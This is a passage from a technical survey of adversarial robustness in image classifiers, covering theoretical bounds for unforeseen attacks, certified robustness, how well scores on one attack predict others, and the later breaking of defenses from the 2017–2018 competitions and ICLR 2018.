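Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, make an assumption about how far attacks move a model's internal features. They compare a known perturbation set S with a larger set T that contains it. L_S(f) is the average over pictures of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within S, and L_T(f) is the same for T. They split the model f into a feature extractor h and a final classifier that turns features into an answer. The variation of h over T is the greatest distance between the features of two allowed versions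 of the same picture, averaged over pictures:

V(h, T) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Their theorem then bounds the extra loss under the larger set:

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

Here σ is the fastest rate at which the final classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with that output. If an attack can move the features only a short distance, it cannot change the output or the loss much either.

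A defender cannot calculate V(h, T) for an attack that nobody has seen. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function s, which bounds variation over the unknown set by variation over the known one. The function must satisfy V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor in the class, and s(V(h, S)) must shrink to zero as V(h, S) does. If such a function exists, the extra loss is at most ρ × σ × s(V(h, S)).

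For example, suppose an image is a single number x, and the feature is h(x) = 0.05x. S allows changes to x of up to 1 in either direction, and T allows changes of up to 3. Two versions of x can then differ by up to 2 under S and 6 under T, so the variations are 0.1 and 0.3. The variation under T is three times the variation under S for every extractor that multiplies x by a constant, so s(v) = 3v. If ρσ is 1 and the loss under S is 0.2, the loss under T is at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

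Now suppose the picture has two numbers. S allows changes only to the left one, and T allows changes to both. If an extractor ignores the left number and depends heavily on the right one, its output does not vary over S but varies greatly over T. No expansion function exists, and a good result on S puts no limit on the loss under T. Dai and colleagues prove this for the extreme case in which S allows no change. The same risk applies to a suite whenever a new attack changes something that none of the suite's attacks change.

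They also prove that a straight line is a suitable function for certain linear feature extractors when the known attack has an Lp limit and the larger set adds an attack with another Lp limit. For neural networks, they have only measurements. They saved 315 versions of ResNet-18 networks during training against attacks limited by each of two norms, L-infinity and L2, and in every comparison a line with a fairly small slope bounded the larger variation. They warn that the bounds can be loose, may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly, and may not apply to neural networks.

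One of their experiments suggests that variation provides information that a robustness score does not. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks against L2 attacks, penalizing variation in only one. Accuracy under the L2 attack was nearly the same, at 66.65% without the penalty and 67.38% with it. When the attacker could also bend the image slightly, accuracy was 0.76% without the penalty and 34.40% with it.

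Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, removed the requirement that one perturbation set contain the other. Their bound on the difference in loss between any two attacks adds up how far each attack can move the model's logits, the raw class scores that the model turns into probabilities. It also includes a term for sampling error, which is about 0.014 at 95% confidence for 10,000 pictures and a loss between 0 and 1. More pictures shrink that term, but how far a new attack can move the logits remains unknown until someone has the attack. The bound also requires a loss that changes gradually, so it does not directly apply to robust accuracy, which counts each answer as right or wrong.

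### Learning from attacks as they arrive

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study what a defender can guarantee without knowing the perturbation set. The guarantee depends on the attacker available to train against.

A perfect attacker finds a mistake whenever the set contains one and otherwise confirms that there is none. With its help, a defender can learn to resist the whole set. Their simplest algorithm repeatedly goes through the training examples, corrects the classifier whenever the attacker finds a mistake, and stops when the attacker finds none on any example.

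The number of corrections is at most the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when some classifier in the class is always right. For example, a class might contain 1,024 classifiers that each divide a line at a different point. A learner can answer with the majority of the classifiers that have made no mistakes so far. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner rules out at least half of the remaining classifiers, so it makes at most ten mistakes.

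The same limit applies to a real attacker who keeps trying after the model is in use, even one who knows the current classifier and switches methods at will. The total number of successful attacks cannot exceed the Littlestone dimension, provided that some classifier in the class resists every attack and that the defender learns the correct label after each success and updates the classifier. The limit holds because the defender also adapts. However, it doesn't predict whether the next attack will succeed, and for some classes it is very large or infinite. For the dividing points on a line, the limit keeps growing as the points are spaced more finely, and Montasser and colleagues show that no learner can avoid that growth.

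Developers who must finish a model before release usually have only an imperfect attack, such as PGD, and the guarantee then covers only that attack. The defender keeps updating the classifier until one version survives enough attempts in a row on fresh examples. That version will probably do well against further attempts by the same attacker. Montasser and colleagues point out that a stronger attacker could do far more damage. They leave open when resistance to the attacker used in training extends to a different one, which is what a held-out suite is supposed to show.

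### Letting the model decline to answer

Goldwasser and colleagues don't restrict the attacker to a perturbation set. The attacker sees the classifier and can then submit any examples, however unlike the training data. No classifier that must always answer can guarantee a low error rate in this setting, because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit it repeatedly until the error rate is 100%. They therefore let the classifier abstain, and use the whole batch of unlabeled test examples to determine where it does.

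The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h in the ordinary way. It then looks for another classifier from the same class that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test examples. The training data can't be used to tell which is right, so Rejectron abstains wherever they differ. It repeats the search until no alternative disagrees with h on more than a small share of the test examples. If the true labeling rule belongs to the class, it is one of the alternatives, so the remaining errors cannot exceed that share.

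With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the attacked batch and the rate of abstention on ordinary examples are both at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

where n is the number of training examples and also of test examples, and d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, ε* is about 6%. With d = 1,000,000, it stays above 100%, and so guarantees nothing, until n passes 50 million. That is a serious limit for large neural networks, whose VC dimensions are very high.

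The guarantee assumes nothing about how the attacks relate to the training data, so it needs neither exchangeability nor a list of attacks. However, the classifier can satisfy it while abstaining on most or all of the attacked inputs. An image filter could send those inputs to a human reviewer, but a system that has to respond immediately may not be able to. The guarantee also requires the correct labels to follow the same rule before and after the attack.

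Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors in a class, which can take impractically long, and later work has concentrated on this problem. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient methods that also work on adversarially chosen examples when a rule in the class fits all the labels. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) extended efficient learning to more classes, including logical rules that join several "and" conditions with "or". For a rule of size s on k yes-or-no inputs, the exponent of k in the running time fell from roughly √s to the order of (log s)².

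*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to systems that take a series of actions and can halt when the training data no longer determine what to do. The gains in speed come from assumptions about the training data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, for instance, obtain their result for logical rules by assuming that every combination of inputs is equally likely in training, which is not true of a collection of photographs.

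### Proving robustness within a stated set

Certified robustness replaces the search for bad inputs with a proof that there are none within a stated distance. In randomized smoothing, a widely used method, the defender runs the classifier on many copies of a picture with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, a small change to the original picture cannot overturn it. The L2 distance within which the answer is certain to stay the same is

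r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(p₁)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₀ is a lower limit on how often the leading answer occurs, and p₁ is an upper limit on how often the runner-up does. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Because the limits are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the certificate holds only with high probability.

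The certificate covers every attack within the radius of 0.64, including adaptive attacks and attacks that nobody has invented, which no suite score can do. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as turning a single pixel from black to white, which moves a picture by at least 1 when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, note that a model certified against L-infinity changes may not be certifiable against L2 changes and does poorly on geometric changes and patches. Certified training for several norms together also improved robustness to geometric changes and patches. A guarantee for a stated set of changes can therefore come with some robustness to others, but the certificate does not cover that extra robustness, which was measured in experiments.

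The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) compares smoothing, which took 2,000 runs of the network per picture in its ImageNet tests, with a substitute that needs less computation but accepts a small rate of false approvals. On unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures, the substitute with a 2% target approved 48.8%, compared with 81.0% for smoothing. The tests still use attacks within an L2 limit, so the substitute reduces computation without covering a wider range of changes.

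Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, add that a certificate shows only that the model's answer will not change for nearby inputs, not that the answer is correct. Researchers can check the answer against the true label, but a deployed system has no true label. If an attacker has already altered a picture before the system receives it, the system can issue a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

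## Checking whether robustness to some attacks forecasts robustness to others

Without further assumptions, researchers cannot prove that a model's score on one attack predicts its score on another, so they have measured the connection. They run several attacks on many models and check whether the models that resist one attack also resist the others. If so, a tester can use a model's score on one attack to make a useful guess about its score on another.

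Two statistics describe how good that guess is. A rank correlation compares the order of the models under two attacks. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. R² is the share of the variation in the second score that a straight-line prediction from the first accounts for. Even with an R² of 0.7, the line's typical error is √(1 − 0.7), or about 55%, of the models' spread in the second score.

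Neither statistic depends on how high the scores are. If a new attack lowered every model's accuracy by exactly 20 points, the old scores would predict the new ones perfectly, even though every model would be less robust than its old score suggested.

Calculating either statistic requires running both attacks on the same models, so the results show how well one known attack predicts another. A tester cannot fit a line for an attack that does not exist yet, so any forecast of robustness to it has to assume that it will behave like an attack already on the list.

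### A comparison of 706 models

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 187 models from published work and trained 519 more, mostly by varying network design and training settings. Nearly all 706 were adversarially trained against a single Lp attack. The paper measured each model's robust accuracy under the kind of attack used in its training, and then under six attacks it calls unforeseen.

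Two of the six are also Lp attacks. One keeps the norm used in training but allows larger changes, for example 12/255 instead of 8/255, and the other swaps L-infinity for L2 or vice versa. The remaining four don't directly limit the size of pixel changes. ReColor alters the picture's colors and StAdv bends it slightly. PPGD and LPA limit how different the altered picture looks to a person, as estimated by a neural network.

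| Models trained against | Number of models | Average drop under the six attacks | Predicted accuracy under the six for a model with a perfect score on its training attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 396 | 18 points | 52% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 239 | 42 points | 35% |
| L-infinity, ImageNet | 56 | 22 points | 52% |

The drops depend on the strength of the new attacks as well as their novelty. In the L2 setting, for instance, one of the six attacks doubles the limit used in training.

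Scores on the training attack predicted scores on other Lp attacks well, with R² above 0.7 in all three settings. R² was higher when the other attack differed only in the size of the change than when it used a different norm. Scores on ReColor also correlated closely with scores on the training attack. The correlation was poor for PPGD, LPA and StAdv, and for L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models R² was close to zero for both LPA and StAdv. Ranking those models by L-infinity accuracy would therefore predict their order under L2 attacks fairly well, but their order under StAdv hardly at all.

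Greater robustness to the training attack can therefore add little robustness to other attacks. Li and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks that one team had trained by the same method. The largest had about 11 times as many weights as the smallest. Its accuracy was 3.9 percentage points higher under the training attack (64.8% versus 60.9%), but its average accuracy under the six unforeseen attacks was only 0.3 points higher (33.9% versus 33.6%).

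The last column of the table extends the fitted lines to a model that is perfectly robust to the type of attack used in training. These figures are less certain than the measured drops. The best L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model reached only 70.7% robust accuracy, so the extrapolation goes well beyond the data and assumes that future models will follow the same line.

The fitted lines also depend on which models the researchers included. They discarded models whose ordinary and robust accuracy added up to less than 110, which left 557, and then tried stricter cutoffs. For L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models, removing the weaker ones lowered R² for ReColor and for the change of norm. The researchers had trained most of the weaker models themselves, while the stronger, published models used more varied methods. The correlation was therefore less reliable among the models a developer would be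 most likely to use. For L2-trained models, stricter cutoffs raised R², because the published models and the researchers' own models followed different lines, and a single line fit the mixed group less well.

Li and colleagues left out models that use randomness, run an optimization for each input or generally give attackers no usable gradients, because standard attacks can make such models look safer than they are. The correlations describe adversarially trained models under attacks that run unchanged on every model, and they give no information about attacks built for a particular defense.

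"Unforeseen" here means only that a model did not train on the attack. The ten CIFAR-10 models with the highest L-infinity accuracy date from 2021 to 2023, and all four non-Lp attacks were already public by then. The study has many models but only six attacks, so it gives little information about how well models would resist a seventh.

### Models that depart from the line

One of the clearest failures of prediction involves hypersphere embedding, a 2020 training method by Pang and colleagues that places a model's internal features on the surface of a sphere. Their CIFAR-10 model ranked 70th by accuracy under the L-infinity attack used in training. It ranked 3rd when Li and colleagues ordered the models by the average of two results, one for the training attack on altered or newly collected pictures and one for the six unforeseen attacks on ordinary pictures.

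The rise came almost entirely from the unforeseen attacks, as a comparison with the models ranked 71st and 1st shows.

| L-infinity rank | Accuracy under the training attack | On changed pictures | Under the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| 70 (Pang and colleagues) | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| 71 | 53.6% | 32.9% | 31.8% |

The 70th and 71st models were practically tied on the training attack but differed by 14 points on the unforeseen ones. The fitted line predicted about 30% for Pang and colleagues' model, which scored 16 points higher. Three other training methods scored 7 to 11 points higher than predicted, including the variation penalty that Dai and colleagues designed for unforeseen attacks. A line fitted mainly to standard adversarial training can therefore be wrong about a method that works differently.

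Part of the surplus could still come from weak attacks. Li and colleagues checked their main Lp attack against AutoAttack, and the results differed by only 0.16 points on average. For the four non-Lp attacks, they used settings from earlier papers. If one of those attacks works badly on networks with hypersphere embedding, the model's true accuracy is lower than 46.2%.

The ranking of two defenses can even reverse between kinds of attack. A network trained in the ordinary way against L-infinity attacks averaged 45.5% on the two unforeseen Lp attacks and 19.1% on the four others. A network that combined the variation penalty with training on perceptually limited attacks averaged 33.6% and 55.0% on the same two groups. However, two of the four other attacks, PPGD and LPA, limit changes in the same way as the attack used to train the second network, so its 55.0% partly measures robustness to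 attacks similar to the one it was trained on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to compare defenses of different kinds.

### The 2019 results on ImageNet-UA

ImageNet-UA shows in more detail how a forecast can fail, because Kang and colleagues varied the strength of training while keeping the architecture the same. They trained six ResNet-50 networks against L-infinity attacks of increasing size. The scores are from 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest. In the table, a score of 100 means that a network does about as well against an attack as a network trained on that attack, and the last column is the average over the six held-out attacks.

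| L-infinity training size | L-infinity score | L2 score | Held-out mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

The L-infinity score and the held-out mean rose together up to a training size of 4. Raising the size from 8 to 32 increased the L-infinity score from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowered the held-out mean from 42.2 to 31.8. The network trained at size 32 had almost twice the L-infinity score of the one trained at size 1, but about the same held-out mean. Kang and colleagues concluded that strong L-infinity training fits a network to L-infinity distortions and makes it less robust to other kinds.

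A tester could have got a warning by checking the L2 scores. Across the six networks, the rank correlation with the held-out mean is 0.31 for the L-infinity score and 0.89 for the L2 score. The networks had trained on L-infinity attacks but never on L2 ones, so L2 was itself a held-out attack, and the L2 score forecast the average of the others well. This is some of the better evidence for holding attacks out, but it comes from six versions of one network, and one of the six attacks in the held-out mean is an L1 attack, which is also an Lp attack.

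Kang and colleagues also trained six networks against L2 attacks. Both Lp scores ranked these six in nearly the same order as the held-out mean did. The one with the highest held-out mean, 50.7, had an L-infinity score of only 79.6, while the network with the top L-infinity score, 89.1, had a held-out mean of 37.5.

### A worked example from ten models

The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, which reports plain accuracy averaged over eight attacks (UA2), also covers models with no adversarial training. Kang and colleagues published detailed results for ten models. The numbers in brackets below are the models' ranks from best to worst, and models tied at zero each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

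| Model | L-infinity accuracy | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large) | 15.3% | 27.7 | 14.3% (4) | 42.6% (1) |
| ViT-base, L-infinity-trained | 57.1% | 25.8 | 52.6% (1) | 26.3% (5) |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity-trained | 58.0% | 22.3 | 39.0% (3) | 23.8% (6) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 0.0% | 19.2 | 0.0% (8.5) | 39.1% (3) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 0.0% | 17.7 | 0.0% (8.5) | 42.5% (2) |
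| Swin-base | 0.0% | 15.2 | 0.0% (8.5) | 31.4% (4) |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 34.1% | 13.9 | 39.7% (2) | 11.9% (8) |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 38.9% | 10.0 | 6.9% (5) | 11.8% (9) |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 0.5% | 6.1 | 0.2% (6) | 17.9% (7) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 1.6 | 0.0% (8.5) | 4.4% (10) |

CutMix varies the training images and involves no attack. Of the ten models, only the four marked L-infinity-trained or L2-trained had adversarial training.

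To find the rank correlation between JPEG and Elastic, subtract the average rank of 5.5 from every rank and call the results a for JPEG and b for Elastic. Then

r = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²) = −11 / √(77.5 × 82.5) ≈ −0.14

For these ten models, the robustness ranking under JPEG barely predicts the ranking under Elastic. But the result changes when the models are split by training method or a different pair of attacks is compared.

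| Pair of attacks | All ten models | Four with adversarial training | Six without |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG and Elastic | −0.14 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| L-infinity and JPEG | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| L-infinity and Elastic | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

JPEG and Elastic agree within each group but disagree overall, because the adversarially trained models do better than the others on JPEG (averaging 34.6% against 2.4%) and worse on Elastic (18.5% against 29.7%). L-infinity and JPEG agree overall, but their correlation of 0.91 mostly reflects the difference between models with adversarial training and models without it. Among the four models that have it, the L-infinity order does not predict the JPEG order. The perfect correlation in the last column means little, since four of the six models score zero on both attacks.

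Ten models are too few to show whether robustness to some attacks forecasts robustness to others. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.14 would be about −0.7 to 0.55. With four models, 4 of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a correlation that high would occur by chance one time in six.

The models are not a random sample either. Kang and colleagues chose several of them because they were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model in the benchmark beat them on every measure. The rest were ResNet-50 baselines. Choosing models from a frontier can create an apparent trade-off, because it excludes large models that are mediocre at everything and includes a model that is poor on one measure only if it is good on another. Because the ten models were hand-picked, they can show that two attacks sometimes rank models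 differently, but not how often that happens among models in general.

### Where Lp scores do predict UA2

In Kang and colleagues' full set of results, Lp robustness and UA2 correlate among adversarially trained models. Training a ResNet-50 against L-infinity attacks of size 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 raised UA2 from 1.6 to 6.4, 7.9 and 10.0 respectively. These scores show no sign of the reversal seen in 2019, although that decline was clear only at larger attack sizes. Training against L2 attacks of size 1, 3 and 5 raised UA2 to 6.4, 12.2 and 13.9. None of these networks was trained on the eight attacks in the suite, so some robustness carried over to attacks of a different kind.

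The relationship between L-infinity accuracy and UA2 does not hold once models without adversarial training are included. ConvNeXt-V2-large has an L-infinity accuracy of zero, yet its UA2 of 19.2 is nearly double that of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. It is also a much larger and newer network, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is unhelpful. Still, a tester who rejected every model with an L-infinity accuracy of zero would reject some of the better models on this suite.

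Random distortions are an even poorer guide. Kang and colleagues ran their attacks on six ResNet-50 networks with random settings instead of searching for damaging ones. The four networks without adversarial training kept between 55.2% and 60.2% accuracy, and the two with it kept 40.6% and 43.2%. When the attacks searched for damaging settings, the four networks without adversarial training kept at most 4.8%, and the two with it kept at least 10.0%. Both tests used the same kinds of distortion, so even a wide range of random changes would have made the less robust networks look better.

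### When two attacks share a weak search

DINOv2 had the highest UA2 in the benchmark without any adversarial training, but its L-infinity accuracy fell from 15.3% under PGD to 0.0% under two attacks from AutoAttack. The same two attacks lowered the accuracy of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

When the limit on PGD's pixel changes rose from 2/255 to 8/255, DINOv2's accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4%, while the ResNet-50's fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. An attacker with four times as much room should normally do far more damage, so the most likely explanation for DINOv2's small drop is that PGD's search was failing on some pictures whatever the limit.

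Kang and colleagues did not rerun the eight core attacks with the stronger search, so DINOv2's 27.7 could be too high by an unknown amount. It might also be roughly right, because the core attacks change pictures in other ways and PGD may not fail as badly on them.

Several core attacks search with PGD, so a model that happens to hinder PGD will do well on all of them, and the scores will correlate for a reason unrelated to robustness. A forecast based on that correlation would fail as soon as an attacker used a better search method.

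### Measurements from 2025

The newer studies cover other models and other kinds of change, and none repeats the comparison of 706 models. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models by 13 methods and compared their accuracy under attack with their accuracy under random changes of limited size. Adversarial training improved both in most cases, while training on random changes improved accuracy under attack much less. Good accuracy under attack is therefore a reason to expect good accuracy under small random changes, but the reverse inference is unsafe.

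This seems to conflict with the ImageNet-UA results, where the two adversarially trained networks did worse on random distortions. Those distortions were much more visible than small pixel noise. Adversarial training had also lowered the two networks' accuracy on clean pictures by about 20 points, more than enough to explain the gap.

Most evidence suggests that robustness to one Lp attack predicts robustness to another. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) tested vision models that predict brain activity. Their results under L2 and L-infinity attacks had a correlation of 0.97, though the models' ranking changed slightly.

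However, in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which includes models that label every pixel in a picture, L-infinity results did not correlate with the other qualities measured. The models resisted L-infinity attacks so poorly that their scores hardly varied. Some of the larger models partly resisted L2 attacks but not L-infinity ones. When an attack defeats nearly every model, its scores cannot rank them, so a correlation near zero may mean only that the attack was too strong for the models tested.

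Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on a broader set of changes, including colored geometric masks, pasted objects, blur and noise, and artistic renderings. The attacks had no access to the models' gradients or weights. A large DINOv2 model had the lowest average attack success rate, at 10.3%. DINOv2 thus came first on two quite different sets of changes, which is mild evidence that a ranking can carry over from one set to another, but neither set included an attack designed for DINOv2.

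Across the 36 models, the attack success rate was about 13 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and about 3 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. When a comparison mixes small and large models, some of the correlation between attacks may therefore come from size alone. Correlation that comes from size would help a tester choose between a small model and a large one, but not between two of similar size.

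Zimmerli and colleagues also tested transfer directly by fine-tuning three ResNet-50 networks on pictures, half of them overlaid with a geometric mask. The robustness the networks gained carried over to masks with a different structure but not to masks in new colors. To a person, both changes are small variations on the same attack. In a separate test with one of the masks, people identified more than 93% of the pictures correctly at every mask strength.

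## Comparing the score with the record of image defenses broken later

The history of image defenses offers some evidence of what happens when somebody sets out to break one particular model, which correlations between known attacks cannot show. Many defenses did well in their first tests, and other researchers later attacked them again. Each pair of results shows how well the first score predicted robustness to the later attack, and whether that attack succeeded through a better search, a new perturbation set or knowledge of the defense.

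### The 2017 competition

In 2017 Google Brain organized a contest between attacks and defenses for the NIPS machine-learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that a designer cannot determine how well a defense works by testing it against attacks prepared in advance, because a new attack may work in a way the designer did not anticipate. They therefore had independent teams write the attacks. They considered the contest weaker evidence than a proof but much closer to real conditions than a designer's own test.

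Teams entered 107 defenses and 156 attacks. Of the attacks, 91 tried to cause any mistake and 65 were targeted, meaning they tried to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. The organizers collected 5,000 new ImageNet-style pictures and kept them secret until the final round. For each batch of 100 pictures, they drew an L-infinity limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. They ran every attack on every batch, trimmed any change that exceeded the limit, and gave the resulting pictures to every defense.

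The attackers could not query the defenses. Most of them attacked several public networks at once and hoped that the pictures would also fool the unknown ones. The organizers computed two numbers for each defense d:

score(d) = (1/|A|) × [sum over attacks a in A of Acc(d, a)]

worst score(d) = min over attacks a in A of Acc(d, a)

Acc(d, a) is the share of the pictures that d labels correctly after attack a, and A is the set of attacks that processed every picture in time. The published point totals imply that A contained 145 attacks. The ranking used only the first number.

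| Rank | Defense | Score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Best of the organizers' baselines | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner, from Tsinghua University, averaged 95.3% accuracy, but one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. That attack hardly affected the average, which would have been 95.9% without it. Like UA2, the score was a fair forecast only against an attacker who picked a method at random. The entry with the highest worst-case score ranked 24th. The targeted attacks probably also raised everyone's average, because Kurakin and colleagues found them much weaker than the others.

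### How the winning defense worked and failed

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes the winning method, which places a second network, the denoiser, in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser estimates the noise an attacker has added and subtracts it from the image.

Their first denoiser learned to restore the original pixels, and it failed. Against attacks of size 16 on the classifier Inception v3, accuracy was 13.8% with this denoiser and 14.4% without it. The denoiser removed much of the noise, but the remainder grew as it passed through the classifier's layers. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a new denoiser to minimize a different quantity:

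loss = ‖f(cleaned picture) − f(original picture)‖₁

The function f gives the classifier's output at one of its last layers, so the denoiser learns to restore that output rather than the picture itself. With this loss, accuracy on the same attacks rose to 69.2%. For the competition, the team trained on 14 kinds of attack, put a denoiser in front of each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' outputs.

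Liao and colleagues had also tested the denoiser on held-out attacks, which they generated on Inception v4, a network they had not used to produce the training attacks. At size 16, accuracy was 72.2% with the denoiser and 41.0% without it. The method therefore passed two held-out tests, first on its designers' own attacks and then on attacks written by other people.

None of those attackers had computed gradients through the denoiser. Even the tests that Liao and colleagues called "white-box" used images made against the classifier alone. In a footnote, they acknowledge that these are properly called oblivious attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know that a defense exists. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used the released code to run PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% at a perturbation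 limit of 4/255, and the attack could also make the classifier output a chosen wrong class with 100% success.

This attack used a familiar perturbation set and search. Athalye and Carlini did not modify PGD, so the attack was static by the usual definition. The only new element was access to the whole system. A fixed suite that included PGD and ran on the complete defense would have exposed the weakness. The case is strong evidence against testing a defense on adversarial images made for another model, but not against every held-out suite.

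Liao and colleagues considered full access unlikely in practice and thought resistance to attackers without it mattered more. Athalye and Carlini answered that any serious attacker would allow for a possible defense, even without knowing its exact weights. They added that, in their experience, defenses that fail under full access tend to fail without it too.

### Two contests in 2018

The 2017 rules required entrants to publish their code, so the next round of attackers could study the winners. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) report in *CAAD 2018* that they won both attack tracks of a contest with nearly the same rules. Their best untargeted attack was a network trained in advance to turn any picture into an attacked one, an approach that had finished fourth in 2017. They compared it with the winning attack from 2017 on 1,000 development pictures.

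| 2017 defense | Errors on clean pictures | Success of the 2017 winning attack | Success of the 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser (1st) | 1.7% | 69.9% | 100% |
| Random resizing (2nd) | 2.9% | 71.5% | 99.9% |

The earlier winning defenses did not hold up, even though the attackers still could not query them. But the perturbation limit was now 32 steps, twice the 2017 maximum, and nobody reran the new attack at 16. Two of the four classifiers inside the denoiser defense were also among the networks that Sharma and colleagues had used to train their attack. The result therefore combines the effects of a larger perturbation set, a better search and knowledge of the defense's published parts. The larger limit alone cannot explain the gap of about 30 points between the new attack and the older one, since both had it, but the older attack also had to run for fewer iterations to meet a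 stricter time limit.

The same team's defense shows how easily a designer can tailor one to a known attack. Their attack made most classifiers answer "jigsaw puzzle" regardless of the picture, so they added a rule that returned the classifier's second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle". Accuracy under their own attack rose from 23.8% to 42.0%, while accuracy under the 2017 winning attack stayed at 44.2%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the gain depended on perfect knowledge of the attack. On a public suite containing that attack, the rule would have raised the score by 18 points without protecting the model any better against other attacks.

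The second contest of 2018, described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), let attackers query a model up to 1,000 times for each picture and revealed only the class that the model chose. A defense's score was now the median, over all pictures, of the smallest L2 change with which any of the five best attacks had fooled the model. A defense could therefore no longer make up for failing against one strong attack by resisting many weak ones.

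All three winning defenses used adversarial training, and they improved slightly on the baselines when the organizers attacked them with full access. Brendel and colleagues considered attacks without queries much easier to resist than attacks made for a specific model. This may explain why a denoiser won in 2017 and adversarial training won here.

The contest did not test the 2017 winners, so it provides no direct result on whether those defenses would have survived queries. Random resizing could not have entered unchanged, because the rules required a model to always give the same answer to the same picture. The 2017 winners did influence the attackers, however. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl noticed that denoising and random transformations both tend to remove fine detail, so they built an attack from smoother noise patterns. It took second place among the targeted attacks. Choosing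 a method partly because of which defenses had done well, as they did, makes attacks non-exchangeable.

### Seven of nine defenses at one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made gradients useless to an attacker but did not eliminate the images that fool the model. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the limits the designers had set.

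The gradients failed for different reasons. Some defenses contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others, including the random resizing described earlier, gave a different gradient each time. Still others ran the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, is an example of the first kind. It replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, each showing whether the value exceeds a threshold. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves every bit the same and occasionally flips one, so an attack has no slope to follow. Buckman and colleagues wrote an attack for these encoded inputs, trained a model against it and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of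 0.031, about 8/255.

One of the paper's own results should have raised doubts about its full-access attack. Images made on a different adversarially trained model reduced accuracy further, to 67%. An attacker with full access can do everything an attacker without it can, so the full-access attack must have missed many damaging images.

Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they computed the model's answer. When they traced the gradient backward, they replaced each yes-or-no answer with a ramp:

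ramp for level k = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

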